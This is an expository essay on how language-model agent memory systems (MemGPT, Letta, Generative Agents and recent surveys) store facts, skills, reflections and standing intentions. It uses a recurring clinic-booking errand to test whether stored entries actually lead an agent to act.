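# What agent memory architectures actually store: facts, skills, reflections or commitments

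## What to check before saying that a memory stores an intention

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, supplying it with tools, inputs and stored text. Designers often give such an agent a memory, a place outside the model where text, code or records stay from one session to the next. A memory can hold the user's birthday, a script for handling refunds, a summary of last month's conversations, or a list of jobs that the agent still has to do. A birthday or a script is useful when somebody brings a task that needs it, but nobody is going to ask for a pending job a second time, because the user handed it over to avoid having to ask again.

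Suppose a user asks an assistant to check a clinic's portal every Monday, book a slot when one opens, and stop if the user finds another doctor. The assistant agrees, and a new entry about the clinic appears in its memory. Whether the assistant checks the portal next Monday depends on what kind of entry it is and what the program around the model does with it.

### How an agent comes to remember anything

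A language model keeps nothing between calls. Each call takes in some text, called the context window, and produces more text. Text outside the window has no effect on that call. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that works on one codebase without a memory. Every Monday it works out the directory layout again and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

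The surrounding program makes up for this with a memory store, meaning anything outside the model's weights from which it can put text back into the context window. Ai (2026), in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, gives a wider definition that also takes in weights updated after deployment. Du describes the traffic between model and store as a loop of writing, managing and reading, in two lines:

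aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t an input x arrives, such as a user's message or the result of a tool call. The function R reads the records relevant to x from the store M. The model, π, receives the input, the retrieved records and the active goals g, and produces an action a. Then U updates the store, using the input, the action, the environment's feedback o and any reward signal r. In a well-designed system, U appends new records and also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes. Fixed rules can trigger these operations ("summarise every twenty turns"), the model can call them as tools, or developers can train the model to manage the store.

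The reading step is already a problem for the clinic request. R uses the current input as its query, so it returns an entry about the clinic when the input is related to clinics. If the user types nothing on Monday morning, R has no query, and in an ordinary chat program there is not even a step t.

Repeatedly summarizing a memory store can also erase an intention it once held. Du describes an agent that handles fifty interactions a day and keeps a rolling summary. On the first day, someone tells it never to call the production database directly. The instruction may survive one round of compression, but rare details like this tend to vanish by the third. The example is hypothetical, though Du says it mirrors problems reported with deployed chatbots and coding assistants. An errand that the user mentioned once, weeks ago, could be lost the same way.

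### Four kinds of entry

A fact is a stored statement about the user, the world or a past event. Ai's example, from a travel-planning assistant, is "the user's passport expires in March 2028". A skill is a stored procedure that the agent can reuse, such as Ai's "on this airline's site, confirm the seat map before payment". A reflection is a general conclusion that the model draws from its own records and stores. In one of Du's examples, the user corrects the date format on three separate days, and the agent stores "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY".

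A standing intention is a stored aim that stays in force across sessions until the agent fulfils it, someone cancels it, or it proves impossible. For the same traveller, one might be "In September 2027, remind the user to renew the passport."

The passport fact and the passport reminder are about the same subject and use mostly the same words, but they go wrong in different ways. If the expiry date is wrong, the entry needs to be corrected. If September 2027 passes and the agent sends no reminder, the entry was correct but the agent failed to act on it. A store can therefore be complete and accurate about everything it describes while the agent does none of what it undertook to do.

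### Where the surveys would put the clinic request

Du borrows the main categories from psychology. Working memory is whatever is in the context window. Episodic memory holds records of particular experiences, semantic memory holds knowledge without the occasion on which the agent acquired it, and procedural memory holds reusable skills and executable plans. The clinic request is split across the last three. The conversation in which the user made it is episodic, "the user wants an appointment" is semantic, and the routine for logging in and booking is procedural. None of these categories marks the request as pending. The formula has a term for aims, g, but g is outside the store. The second line shows how M changes from one step to the next, but no line shows how g changes, so the formula doesn't specify how an aim from this week's session gets into g next Monday.

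*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Du's four classes and adds sensory memory, a brief buffer for raw input. It also sorts 218 papers by whom the memory serves. In this scheme, memory centred on the user holds "persistent user facts", which include goals, preferences and constraints. But a goal stored as a fact about the user only describes the user, and that description can be true even when the agent does nothing about the goal.

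*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides memory differently. Factual memory records knowledge from the agent's interactions with users and the environment, experiential memory improves its problem-solving through past tasks, and working memory manages information during a single task. The paper's formalism splits writing into two operators. Formation turns tool outputs, reasoning traces and partial plans into candidate memories, and evolution merges these into the store, resolves conflicts and discards what is of little use. Because partial plans can become candidate memories, the scheme allows for unfinished business. However, retrieval builds its query from the current observation and a task specification Q, which covers the user's instruction and the description of the goal. Q is a separate input that normally stays fixed for the length of a task, so the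 formalism assumes that the agent already has a task.

Ai classifies entries by how a system has to match them. Constants are facts, which the system matches to a query by content. Functions are skills, which map inputs to outputs and which the system matches to a task by applicability. Operators are preferences, values and styles. They take a function and return a modified one, and the system matches them by scope, that is, for whom and when they hold. Ai sums up the handling of a task as y = h(f)(x; C), where an operator h modifies a skill f and the agent applies the result to the task input x with the help of the facts C. Of all the surveys' categories, the operator comes closest to an intention. "Never book red-eye flights, even when cheaper" stays in force indefinitely and shapes conduct, but only conduct that is already under way. Without a task input x, h has nothing to modify, and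 the clinic request has to produce that input.

A designer can write an intention as plain text into a semantic, episodic or procedural store, but these categories do not show whether the agent still has to carry it out. Finding well-ordered records of all three types does not establish whether the agent will do anything unprompted.

### What a commitment adds to a plan

Deliberation takes time, and the world may change while an agent is still weighing its options. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposes an architecture in which plans reduce the amount of reasoning still to do. A plan library holds "plans-as-recipes", which amount to beliefs about which actions would be useful for which effects under which conditions. A separate store holds the plans that the agent has adopted. By the same distinction, a stored skill for booking appointments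 does not mean that the agent is going to book one.

Adopting a plan changes an agent's later reasoning in three ways. The agent now has to work out how to carry out the plan. It rules out options that conflict with the plan, through what Bratman and colleagues call a compatibility filter. It can also plan other things on the assumption that this one will happen. In the clinic example, an agent that has taken on the request works out how to log in, doesn't schedule a phone call during the appointment, and arranges the user's other errands around it. Commitment means that the intention shapes later conduct in these ways, and that the agent acts on it without deciding afresh each time.

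Plans in this sense are partial. An agent may decide to buy a book but leave open which shop and which credit card to use, just as the clinic request leaves open which slot to take. Plans are also stable but revocable. Bratman and colleagues add a second mechanism, the filter override, which holds the conditions under which an agent should suspend a plan and weigh it against alternatives. They acknowledge that these conditions need careful setting, because a plan that every unexpected event reopens saves no deliberation, while an agent that never reopens its plan fails to react when its expectations turn out wrong.

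The architecture characterises a plan by its role in later reasoning and action. An observer can look for that role in a program's behaviour, which mostly avoids the question of whether a language-model agent has a mind with which to intend anything.

Bratman and colleagues say less about when exactly a plan should end. In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, made that the centre of their theory: to specify how an agent is committed to a goal is to specify the conditions under which it can drop the goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, restate the definition in a slightly different form. An agent x has a persistent goal p, relative to a reason q, when

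PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL[BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p)]

BEL and GOAL stand for what the agent believes and what it has as a goal; ◇p means that p holds at some point from now on, and □¬p means that it never will. The formula means that the agent believes p is not yet the case, has the goal of bringing p about, and keeps that goal until it believes that p has come about, that p never will, or that the reason q no longer holds. For the clinic, p is that the user has an appointment there, and q is that the user still needs a doctor. Booking a slot makes p true, which ends the goal. If the clinic closes its list for good, the goal ends because p is impossible. "Stop if I find another doctor" describes a case where q no longer holds. Many requests to assistants have such a q, which people often leave unsaid.

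Levesque and colleagues mainly studied goals that two agents share. If one of two jointly committed agents privately discovers that the goal has been achieved or is impossible, it drops the original commitment and takes on a new one, to tell the other. The same applies to delegated errands, so an agent that books the slot still has to tell the person who asked for it.

### Remembering to do something

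The logic specifies when an agent may drop an intention and assumes that the agent remembers it until then. People often forget what they intended to do. Psychologists study this ability as prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right later moment without being asked again. Retrospective memory is recalling past information when a question or task calls for it, and it includes episodic, semantic and procedural memory. Agent designers who borrowed those three labels from psychology left out prospective memory.

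Psychologists usually divide prospective remembering into stages. In the version used in a meta-analytic review, *The effects of licit and illicit recreational drugs on prospective memory*, a person forms and encodes an intention, spends an interval on other activity, meets a cue that triggers a search for the intention, and carries it out. The review excluded studies whose task lacked a filled delay or gave participants an external reminder, with good reason, since either makes the task easier. *A Meta-Analysis and Critical Review of Prospective Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorder* points out that without a delay, a person can keep the intention in mind throughout, and the task becomes one of vigilance. The same is true for an agent that watches a download and reports when it finishes, all within one context window.

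Every such task also has a retrospective part, which is remembering what to do and on what occasion. The prospective part is remembering, when the occasion comes, that something is due. *An investigation into prospective memory in children with developmental dyslexia* follows this distinction and includes a last phase that other accounts often omit, in which the person registers having done the task so as not to repeat it. The distinction matters for judging agents because an assistant that answers "What did I ask you about the clinic?" with a perfect account of the request has shown only the retrospective part. Recent benchmarks test agents for the prospective part.

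An intention's trigger is either an event or a time at which the intention is due. *Is binding decline the main source of the ageing effect* gives the example of taking out a tray of cookies when the timer rings (event-based) or in thirty minutes (time-based). Researchers generally regard time-based intentions as harder, because nothing outside the person signals the moment. How such intentions come to mind is still an open question. *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory* reports a study of healthy people doing an everyday task. On 67% of the occasions when the intention came back to them, something incidental in their surroundings or thoughts had prompted it, while 24% were spontaneous and 9% came from deliberate planning.

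All of those routes need somebody who keeps seeing and thinking between one Monday and the next. A language model does not run between calls. Yang (2026) notes in *Proactive AI* that once the user stops typing, a chat system no longer has a trigger to take part again. In an agent, any stray association of the kind that would remind a person of the clinic has to come from a component that someone built.

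### Five checks

Put together, the philosophy and the psychology give five questions to ask of an entry in a memory store.

1. Does the entry state an aim? There should be something that is not yet the case and that the agent is to bring about or do. "The user is looking for a doctor" describes a situation; "get the user an appointment at the clinic" gives the agent something to achieve. If nobody could tell from the entry what would count as done, it fails.

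2. Does it survive the session? Close the session, open another and see whether the entry is still in the store with its conditions intact. Given what Du describes, it is worth looking again after several rounds of summarising, since "stop if I find another doctor" is just the kind of clause that a summary drops.

3. Does something bring it up at the right moment without a request? Look for the component that does this, such as a clock or a listener for incoming events. Search by similarity to the user's latest message does not count. A rule that copies the entry into every prompt counts for half: the entry will be there at every call, but only if a call takes place.

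4. Does it then govern action? Once the entry is in the context window, the agent should act on it, and should treat conflicting options as conflicting. An assistant that announces on Monday "You wanted to check the clinic's portal" has handed the errand back. Acting does not always mean acting at once. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper without experiments, stresses that having a durable intention does not settle when it should become behaviour, and that an agent may rightly defer or hold back. If the portal is down on Monday morning, trying again in the afternoon is a pass.

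5. Can the user or the program revise it and retire it? The exits are those of the persistent goal: done, impossible, or no longer wanted for the original reason. Yang gives a small example of what happens otherwise. A user mentions an interview the next day, the system prepares a good-luck message for the morning, the user then reports that the interview is off, and a fixed timer sends the message anyway. Yang proposes to treat unsent messages as "conditional intentions", which the system reconsiders against the latest context before it sends anything.

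Questions 4 and 5 are in tension, as Bratman and colleagues foresaw. An agent has no commitment if it reconsiders every Monday whether to keep checking the portal, but it is too committed if it books a slot a month after the user has found another doctor. The checks also need different kinds of inspection. Reading the store is enough to show whether an entry states an aim and is still there. Finding out what brings the entry up requires reading the program's code or documentation. Only running the agent for a while, and changing some of the circumstances, will show whether the entry governs action and goes away when it should.

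### One request stored four ways

An agent can store the clinic request in any of the four forms, and each entry would look reasonable to a user who opened the memory page.

| Stored as | The entry might read | What brings it back | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | "The user wants an appointment at the clinic and asked for Monday checks of its portal." | A message or task about doctors or the clinic | The trigger, and any hold on what the agent does |
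| Skill | "To book at the clinic: log in, open Appointments, pick the earliest free slot, confirm." | A request to book | Who wants the appointment, when to look, when to stop |
| Reflection | "The user worries about access to medical care and likes errands done without reminders." | Conversation or planning that touches on the user's habits or health | The clinic, Monday, the booking and the stop condition |
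| Standing intention | "Aim: an appointment for the user. Each Monday, check the portal. If a slot is free, book it. Stop if the user finds another doctor. Status: open." | A clock, if the program has one | The know-how, which has to come from a skill |

The entry stored as a fact is the easiest to mistake for an intention, because a capable model can make up for much of what the entry lacks. If the user opens a conversation on a Monday and the search returns the entry, the model may well conclude that it should look at the portal, and do so. An outside observer couldn't distinguish this from the behavior of an agent with a standing intention. But the check depends on both events happening by chance. In a week when the user is travelling and writes nothing, the model doesn't check the portal, and no error appears anywhere.

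The skill gives the agent a procedure, but the agent has not adopted a plan to carry it out. The reflection has lost the most, because the generalising that makes reflections useful also removes the particular clinic and day. It may still make the agent more considerate in other conversations.

Even the full record, for which some designers provide separate fields for trigger, action and status, does nothing until a program reads it on a Monday. It also raises two problems that don't come up with the other versions. First, a typical portal does not notify the agent when an appointment slot opens, so the agent checks every Monday instead and will miss a slot that opens on Tuesday and is taken on Wednesday. Second, "done" can mean either that the agent has finished this week's check or that it has booked an appointment. A program that confuses the two will either close the whole record after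 the first Monday without a free slot, or leave it open after booking and book a second appointment a week later.

The stop condition is probably the hardest part. The user is more likely to mention a new doctor in passing ("my new GP says I should sleep more") than to give an instruction about the clinic's portal, and the clinic record probably won't be in the context window at the time. For the agent to stop, whatever process writes to the store that day must connect the remark to the open intention, find its record and close it. Otherwise the store will contain both a correct new fact about the user's doctor and an instruction to keep looking for one.

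## Paged memory: MemGPT and Letta

The simplest memory design keeps all text in the context window, since text outside it has no effect on a call, but in 2023 context windows were too small for this. The original GPT-4 could read about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) per call, or roughly 140 chat messages by the estimate in *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023). *MemGPT* adapts a technique from operating systems, which make a machine appear to have more memory than it does by moving blocks of data, called pages, between main memory and disk. MemGPT similarly moves text between the context window and a database, and the language model chooses what to move.

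### How MemGPT moves text in and out

The prompt has three parts. The first is a set of read-only system instructions that explain the storage areas and the functions for using them. The second is the working context, a fixed-size block of free text that changes only when the model calls an editing function. The prompts in the paper's appendix use the name "core memory" for this block, and Letta, the successor to MemGPT, kept that name. The third part is a queue of recent messages, function calls and results, which starts with a running summary of the messages that have dropped out of it.

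MemGPT keeps two databases outside the prompt, recall storage and archival storage. The program automatically copies every message into recall storage. Archival storage holds texts of any length, but only those that someone, usually the model, puts there. The model can read either database only by running a search, which puts the results in the prompt.

With the paper's example thresholds and GPT-4's window of 8,192 tokens, the program adds a warning about "memory pressure" once the prompt passes 70% of the window, or about 5,700 tokens. The model can then copy whatever seems important from the queue into core memory or archival storage. It has about 2,500 tokens left to do this, or some fifty short messages. When the window is full, the program flushes the queue by removing messages amounting to about half the window and generating a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages.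 The originals stay in recall storage indefinitely, where the model can search for them.

All the model's dealings with memory are function calls. The model writes a call as its output, and the program checks the arguments, carries out the call and puts the result into the prompt. That includes errors, such as the one that comes back when the model tries to add text to a full context. If the model needs to continue after a call, it sets a flag named request_heartbeat, and the program runs it again straight away. Without the flag, the program waits for the next outside event. (In other systems a heartbeat is a periodic signal that prompts an agent to look for due work. MemGPT's flag only keeps a chain of calls going, and newer Letta agents do without it, according to Letta's *Architecture Migration Guide*.)

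### What the experiments measured

Packer and colleagues' main conversational test, deep memory retrieval, used a dataset in which people playing fixed personas chat over five sessions of about a dozen messages each. For each conversation, a language model wrote a question that a speaker could answer only by remembering the earlier sessions. An example is "Do you remember what I got the last time I went to Hawaii?", where the correct answer is "a shell necklace". Another model graded the replies. GPT-4 Turbo scored 35.3% on its own and 93.4% with MemGPT. GPT-4 rose from 32.1% to 92.5%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 38.7% to 66.9%.

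The comparison was not quite even. The models on their own were given a lossy summary of the five sessions, while MemGPT could search the full transcript. Sixty messages come to about 3,000 tokens at the paper's estimate of 50 tokens a message, so the transcript would have fit in GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000-token context window, but the paper has no baseline that simply puts it in the prompt. The baselines were also told to reply "NO ANSWER" when they lacked the information, whereas MemGPT was told to give its best guess, and the marking model was told to mark generously. Guessing can hardly account for a gap of 58 points. Still, the result mostly shows that, for models now three years old, a searchable transcript is better than a summary for looking up details.

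The test also measures only retrospective memory. The instructions for writing the questions include a sample chat in which one speaker agrees to take the other surfing "this Sunday around noon". An agent could be asked what the two arranged, but the test could not show whether it would bring up the lesson on Sunday, because the agent acts only when asked a question.

A smaller experiment came closer by having the agent open a new session itself. Packer and colleagues scored its first message by its similarity to the facts in the persona descriptions. MemGPT with GPT-4 scored 0.868, against 0.800 for openers written by people, and they found that storing information in core memory was key to this result. So the agent does bring up information from core memory unasked once a session has begun. But the score rewards mentioning facts such as the user's hobbies, so an agent that opened with "a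 slot has come free at the clinic" would get no credit for being useful or on time.

Two tests on documents show how much the design depends on the model continuing to search. When answering questions from a Wikipedia archive, MemGPT often stopped paging through the search results before it reached the end. In the other test, each value the model looked up could be the key to another, up to four lookups deep. MemGPT succeeded at every depth with GPT-4, but with GPT-4 Turbo it began to fail at two levels because it made too few lookups. In both tests, the model sometimes stopped early even though it had a question to guide its search, which it wouldn't have with a pending errand.

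### Objectives and timed events

Packer and colleagues write that the model can edit its main context to reflect its "current objectives and responsibilities", which bears directly on intentions. Core memory is free text, so it can hold "get the user an appointment at the clinic" as easily as the user's birthday. But they describe its purpose in conversation as holding key facts, preferences and other important information about the user and the agent's persona. They don't provide a separate place for objectives, and none of the experiments tests whether the model writes any down or acts on them later.

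The other idea is that events other than a user's message can start a call. In MemGPT, these include system warnings, a user logging in or finishing an upload, and timed events that run the agent on a regular schedule, even when no user has written anything. The program turns each event into a plain text message and adds it to the prompt. The 2023 design could therefore already accommodate the clock that the clinic request needs.

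In the paper, though, a timed event starts a call but isn't linked to any particular entry in memory. If the clinic request is in core memory when the clock goes off on Monday, the model reads the event and the request together and can check the portal. If the request is in archival storage, the event may state only the day and hour, and the model has to start a search for anything that might be due. A developer could make this search more likely by adding a system instruction to look for open errands at every timed event. None of the paper's experiments covers recall at a timed event, since each starts with a question or the opening of a chat, although later benchmarks have tested Letta on delayed intentions.

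### Letta in late 2026

The open-source project began as MemGPT and was renamed Letta when its scope grew beyond the paper, according to Letta's *Prompts for Vibecoding*. Its documentation now covers two generations of memory.

The older generation consists of memory blocks, which developed directly from MemGPT's working context. According to Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*, a block has a label, a description of its purpose, a value (the text itself) and a size limit in characters. The program puts every attached block in the prompt, so the model never has to search for it. Two common labels, "persona" and "human", come with ready-made descriptions. The "persona" block is for details about the agent's own character and conduct, and the "human" block is for key details about the person it is talking to. Letta stresses that an agent relies mainly on the description when deciding what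 to write in a block.

Several agents can share one block, and each sees what the others write. A developer can also make a block read-only, for instance to give all agents the same company policies. If two processes replace the text of a shared block at the same time, the later write erases the earlier one.

None of the four parts of a block is a due date or a status, though Letta mentions "state tracking" as a possible use and developers can choose any label. A 2024 course lesson, *Programming agent memory*, adds a "tasks" block with a task-queue function to the "persona" and "human" blocks. Such a block gives objectives their own place, which the MemGPT paper does not, but only in agents whose developers add one.

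Letta is replacing its blocks-only programming interface with one that has file-based memory. Letta's *MemFS* describes the new system, in which an agent's memory is a folder of text files under version control, so each saved edit leaves a record of what changed. Files at the top level go into the prompt on every turn, as core memory did. (Older agents keep these files in a directory named "system".) Subfolders with their own index stay out of the prompt. A top-level index lists them, and the model opens a file when its name looks relevant. Search by meaning requires an add-on.

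Letta's *Memory & dreaming* describes background "dreaming" agents that review recent conversations, consolidate "useful lessons" and update the memory while the main agent carries on with its work. They start either after a set number of steps or when the program summarises a conversation that has grown too long. Developers can instead have the program remind the main agent to update its own memory, according to Letta's *Memory*. Both dreaming triggers depend on activity, so if the user goes away for a fortnight and nothing else runs the agent, no dreaming takes place. Even when it does take place, dreaming edits files rather than visiting the clinic's portal.

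### What the defaults invite the model to write

Letta recommends using the top-level files for the agent's identity, the user's important preferences, durable facts about a project and critical workflow rules. In *initializing-memory*, a set of instructions that an agent loads when it sets up or reorganises its memory, Letta says that the always-loaded text is for "durable knowledge" and that the agent should exclude transient items such as specific commits, session notes and "current tickets".

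A ticket is the closest programming equivalent of the clinic request, since both are work that somebody has asked for and not yet received. Letta sensibly keeps tickets out of the prompt, because text there takes up space at every call and a pile of stale tickets would distract the model. But the rule sorts entries by how long they stay true, which works badly for errands. The clinic request may stay open for months and then suddenly become worthless, so a model that follows the instructions could reasonably put it in the prompt or leave it out.

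Two further pieces of advice suggest leaving the clinic request out. The first, "Generalize, don't memorize", means that the agent should store patterns and rely on searching the message history for raw events. It might then keep "the user likes errands done without reminders" and drop the errand. The second is a rule of thumb that anything belongs outside the always-loaded files if removing it would not materially affect responses in the near term, and the clinic request affects no response on six days out of seven.

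The instructions ask the agent to learn the user's goals, including their purpose in life, but the aim is to understand the user better, and the result is a description of the user. An agent can still keep a list of open errands in a top-level file. A user can ask for one, and a careful model may make one unprompted. The defaults were written with coding assistants in mind, whose users typically come back the next day and say what they want done.

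### Where the clinic request can end up

Suppose the user makes the clinic request early in a long conversation. The agent may save the text to core memory (or a top-level file), to archival storage, or to neither. If it saves the text to neither, only a summary of it remains in the prompt after the next flush. The five checks give different results in these three cases.

| Check | Core memory | Archival storage | Summary after a flush |
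|---|---|---|---|
| States an aim | Yes, if the model writes what it is to achieve and not just what the user wants | Yes, on the same condition | Perhaps at first; later it may say only that the user is looking for a doctor |
| Survives the session | Yes, until someone overwrites it | Yes | Only in that conversation, and with less detail after each round |
| Comes up without a request | Half: it is in every call but starts none | No | Half, while the conversation lasts |
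| Governs action | Probably, if a call takes place on a Monday and the model notices the day | Only after a successful search | Doubtful, since it reads as an account of the past |
| Can be revised and retired | Yes, with one edit | Not easily by the agent | Only when the program writes a new summary |

Core memory does best on the stop condition, which looked like the hardest part of the request. When the user mentions a new doctor in passing, the entry about the clinic is in the same prompt, so the model only needs to connect the two and delete the entry. But the errand shares limited space with everything else. Letta's examples limit each block to 5,000 characters, and once a block is full, the model has to cut something before it can add more. If the block is shared, another process may also replace the whole text and omit the line about the clinic, which ends the intention although it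 has been neither fulfilled nor cancelled. File-based memory is safer in this respect because the version history still contains the deleted line.

An agent can save a request in full to archival storage and still fail to act on it. Suppose the user asks on a Wednesday for the Monday checks. By Friday the conversation has filled 70% of the window, the warning appears, and the model inserts the full request, including the stop condition, into archival storage. The flush then removes the original messages from the prompt, and the summary doesn't mention the clinic. On Monday morning the user writes nothing, so the model isn't called. In the afternoon the user asks for a soup recipe. The prompt now contains the system instructions, core memory, the summary and the latest messages. None of these refers to a clinic, so the model has no reason to search for one and only provides the recipe. Much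 the same happens the following Monday.

A month later, the user asks what happened about the clinic. The model searches the archive, finds the entry and repeats every detail of the request correctly, but it has never checked the portal. Its answer would still get full marks on a deep memory retrieval question.

This follows from how archival storage works. Letta's *Archival memory* states that the agent has to query these entries on demand and that they cannot be pinned to the context window. Agents also cannot easily change or delete them, so even an agent that learned of the new doctor would have trouble closing the errand. An earlier edition of the page, Letta's *Archival Memory*, advises developers to put frequently changing state in memory blocks instead. By that advice, a record with an open or closed status does not belong in the archive.

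In the file-based system, a file in a subfolder takes the place of the archive, and the agent is somewhat more likely to return to an errand stored there. If the agent names the subfolder "open-errands", that name appears in the index at every call and serves as a small reminder. The model still has to open the file, and a person or program still has to start the call.

The third possibility is that the model saves nothing and the request survives only in the summary. This carries the same risk as Du's example of the production database, though Letta's current method is gentler than the flush in the MemGPT paper. According to Letta's *Compaction (summarization)*, the program by default summarises about the oldest 30% of the messages and keeps the rest word for word. A separate model, usually a small one, writes the summary, which can run to 50,000 characters. With that much room, a request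 is more likely to be lost because the summarising model gives it low priority than because space runs out. A request from the start of a conversation is also among the first to be summarised.

Letta's guide *Compaction prompts* recommends telling the summarising model to preserve current goals and unresolved threads explicitly, and to include a section for next actions and what the agent should keep doing. It suggests custom instructions when the default summary loses important continuity. A developer who follows this guide has a fair chance of keeping the clinic request through many rounds of compaction.

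Even a perfect summary, however, is available only in the conversation it belongs to, while all of an agent's conversations share its memory files. If the user starts a new conversation on Monday, the agent will have the files but not the summary. The original messages remain in storage and the agent has tools to retrieve them, as Letta's *Introduction to Stateful Agents* points out, but as with the archive, it needs a reason to look. Dreaming offers another chance to preserve the request, because it can start just as messages leave the window, but the background agent is looking for lessons and may not count an errand as one.

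### Putting the errand on a schedule

None of these places can start a call on Monday morning, so Letta has a separate feature for that. Letta's *Schedules* describes one-time and recurring prompts that the program sends to the agent at set times. The agent can create them itself when a user asks for something in chat. A schedule consists mainly of a name, a description, a time and the prompt text. Recurring schedules run on UTC, so a check at nine every Monday morning in summer for a user on the American west coast has the time expression "0 16 * * 1". When the clocks go back in November, the same check runs at eight.

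By default each run opens a new conversation without the discussion in which the user explained what they wanted, so the prompt has to include the request. In *scheduling-tasks*, the instructions for this feature, Letta tells the agent to write a message that will still make sense when it arrives later. Its example of a bad prompt is "reminder". The good example includes what the user asked for, what the agent should check and what it should do about the result. A prompt for the clinic might read: "The user wants an appointment at the clinic. See whether memory mentions another doctor. If not, look at the portal, book a free slot, tell the user and delete this schedule."

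This is close to a full record of a standing intention. It contains an aim and instructions for the model, outlasts the session, and starts a call without the user. It also separates the two meanings of "done", since one Monday's run can finish while the schedule stays active until the agent books a slot.

Ending the errand is still the weak point, because a recurring schedule stays active until someone explicitly cancels it. If the user mentions the new doctor on a Tuesday, the schedule's text is not in that day's prompt, which is why the sample prompt includes an instruction to look in memory first. A line in core memory, such as "Monday clinic checks running; cancel if the user finds another doctor", would also cover this gap, because core memory is in every prompt. The agent has to write both the schedule and the core memory line and keep them consistent. It cannot edit a schedule in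 place, so each change means creating a new schedule and deleting the old one.

A schedule can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. A server triggers the schedules that Letta stores in its cloud, but if a run needs a particular computer that is offline, the run fails and no other machine takes over. A local schedule works only while a Letta session is open on the user's machine, so a Monday morning check won't happen if the laptop stays shut. One-time local tasks that are more than five minutes overdue may be marked as missed.

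Letta stores schedules separately from what it calls memory, either in its cloud or in a file on the user's computer outside the folder of memory files. A user who reads the entire memory to see what the agent still has to do could miss the clinic errand. To find it, they would have to ask the agent for its schedules or run the command that lists them.

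## Reflections and plans: generative agents

Letta stores an agent's schedule separately from its memory, whereas an older design puts everything in one list. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built Smallville, a simulated town much like The Sims, with 25 characters run by a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each character is a separate agent whose memory holds what it has observed, what it has concluded from that, and what it plans to do. The goal was believable behaviour, and the paper notes that describing characters as acting or going places is shorthand. But a character that has to be at a party at five o'clock faces much the same task as an assistant that has to check a clinic's portal on Monday.

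The simulation runs every character at every time step, so it calls the model even when little is happening. This removes one obstacle present in MemGPT. Whether a character acts on an intention then depends on the text in those calls.

### The memory stream and how it ranks entries

The memory stream is a list of entries, each with a description in plain English, a creation time and the time of its last retrieval. Most entries are observations, such as "The refrigerator is empty". The program creates a character's first memories by splitting up a paragraph about the character's job and relationships. Reflections and plans later go into the same list.

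The stream soon outgrows the context window, so the program scores every entry against the current situation, which serves as the query:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of hours of game time since the program last retrieved the entry, so it halves in just under six days. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the program creates the entry. The program prompts the model to rate how poignant the memory is, with brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings (lists of numbers representing meaning) of the entry and the query. The program rescales each component so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds the components with every weight α set to 1 and puts the highest-scoring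 entries into the prompt until the window is full.

Suppose an assistant has this kind of memory and only three entries at nine on Monday morning. The user made the clinic request five days ago (recency 0.55), mentioned a brother's engagement two days ago (0.79) and mentioned making leek soup an hour ago (0.995). The model has rated their importance 4, 8 and 2. For a query about soup or about clinics, assume a similarity of 0.7 for the matching entry, 0.19 for the engagement and 0.1 for the remaining one. After rescaling, the scores are:

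| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance to soup | Score for soup | Relevance to clinics | Score for clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the clinic's portal every Monday | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| The user's brother got engaged | 0.53 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.68 | 0.15 | 1.68 |
| The user is making leek soup | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The clinic request ranks last when the user asks about soup. Even when the query is about clinics, it ranks only second, because the engagement is more poignant and more recent. This makes no difference with three entries, which all fit in the prompt, but it could keep the request out if there were thousands.

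*Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the score for coding agents, with weights of 0.5 for recency, 2 for importance and 3 for relevance. It also has the model rate an entry's future relevance to the work instead of its poignancy, which seems a better criterion for errands. With these weights, the clinic request would rank first for the clinic query but still last for the soup query.

### How the model writes a reflection

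Park and colleagues added reflections because characters with only observations generalised badly. With only observations to draw on, a student named Klaus Mueller was asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with and picked Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he saw most often but only in passing. When his memory also held reflections, he picked Maria, who shares his interest in research.

The program adds up the importance ratings of the latest events and starts a round of reflection when the sum exceeds 150. Nineteen events rated 8 would be enough, or 76 rated 2. In practice, this happened two or three times a day. The model first reads the 100 most recent entries and names the three most salient high-level questions they could answer, such as "What topic is Klaus Mueller passionate about?" The program uses each question as a query to retrieve matching entries. The model then infers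 five insights from a numbered list of these entries and cites the ones that support each insight. A typical insight is "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification", with four entries cited as evidence.

The program stores the insight in the stream with pointers to the cited entries. Later rounds can retrieve and build on it, so reflections form trees, with observations as the leaves and increasingly abstract statements above them.

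The prompt elicits inferences from statements about a person, and these are usually further statements about that person. *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023) treats the whole procedure as summarisation, first into three questions and then into insights with citations. A summary may preserve an aim that was already in the records, but the procedure doesn't require one and has no field for a due date. Park's lecture *Architecting Generative Agents* (2024) shows side by side two entries from the memory of Isabella, who runs the café. The plan is "Let's decorate the cafe later this afternoon", and the reflection is "I enjoy organizing events and making people feel welcome". If the café is still undecorated that evening, Isabella has failed to carry out the plan, but the reflection may still be true.

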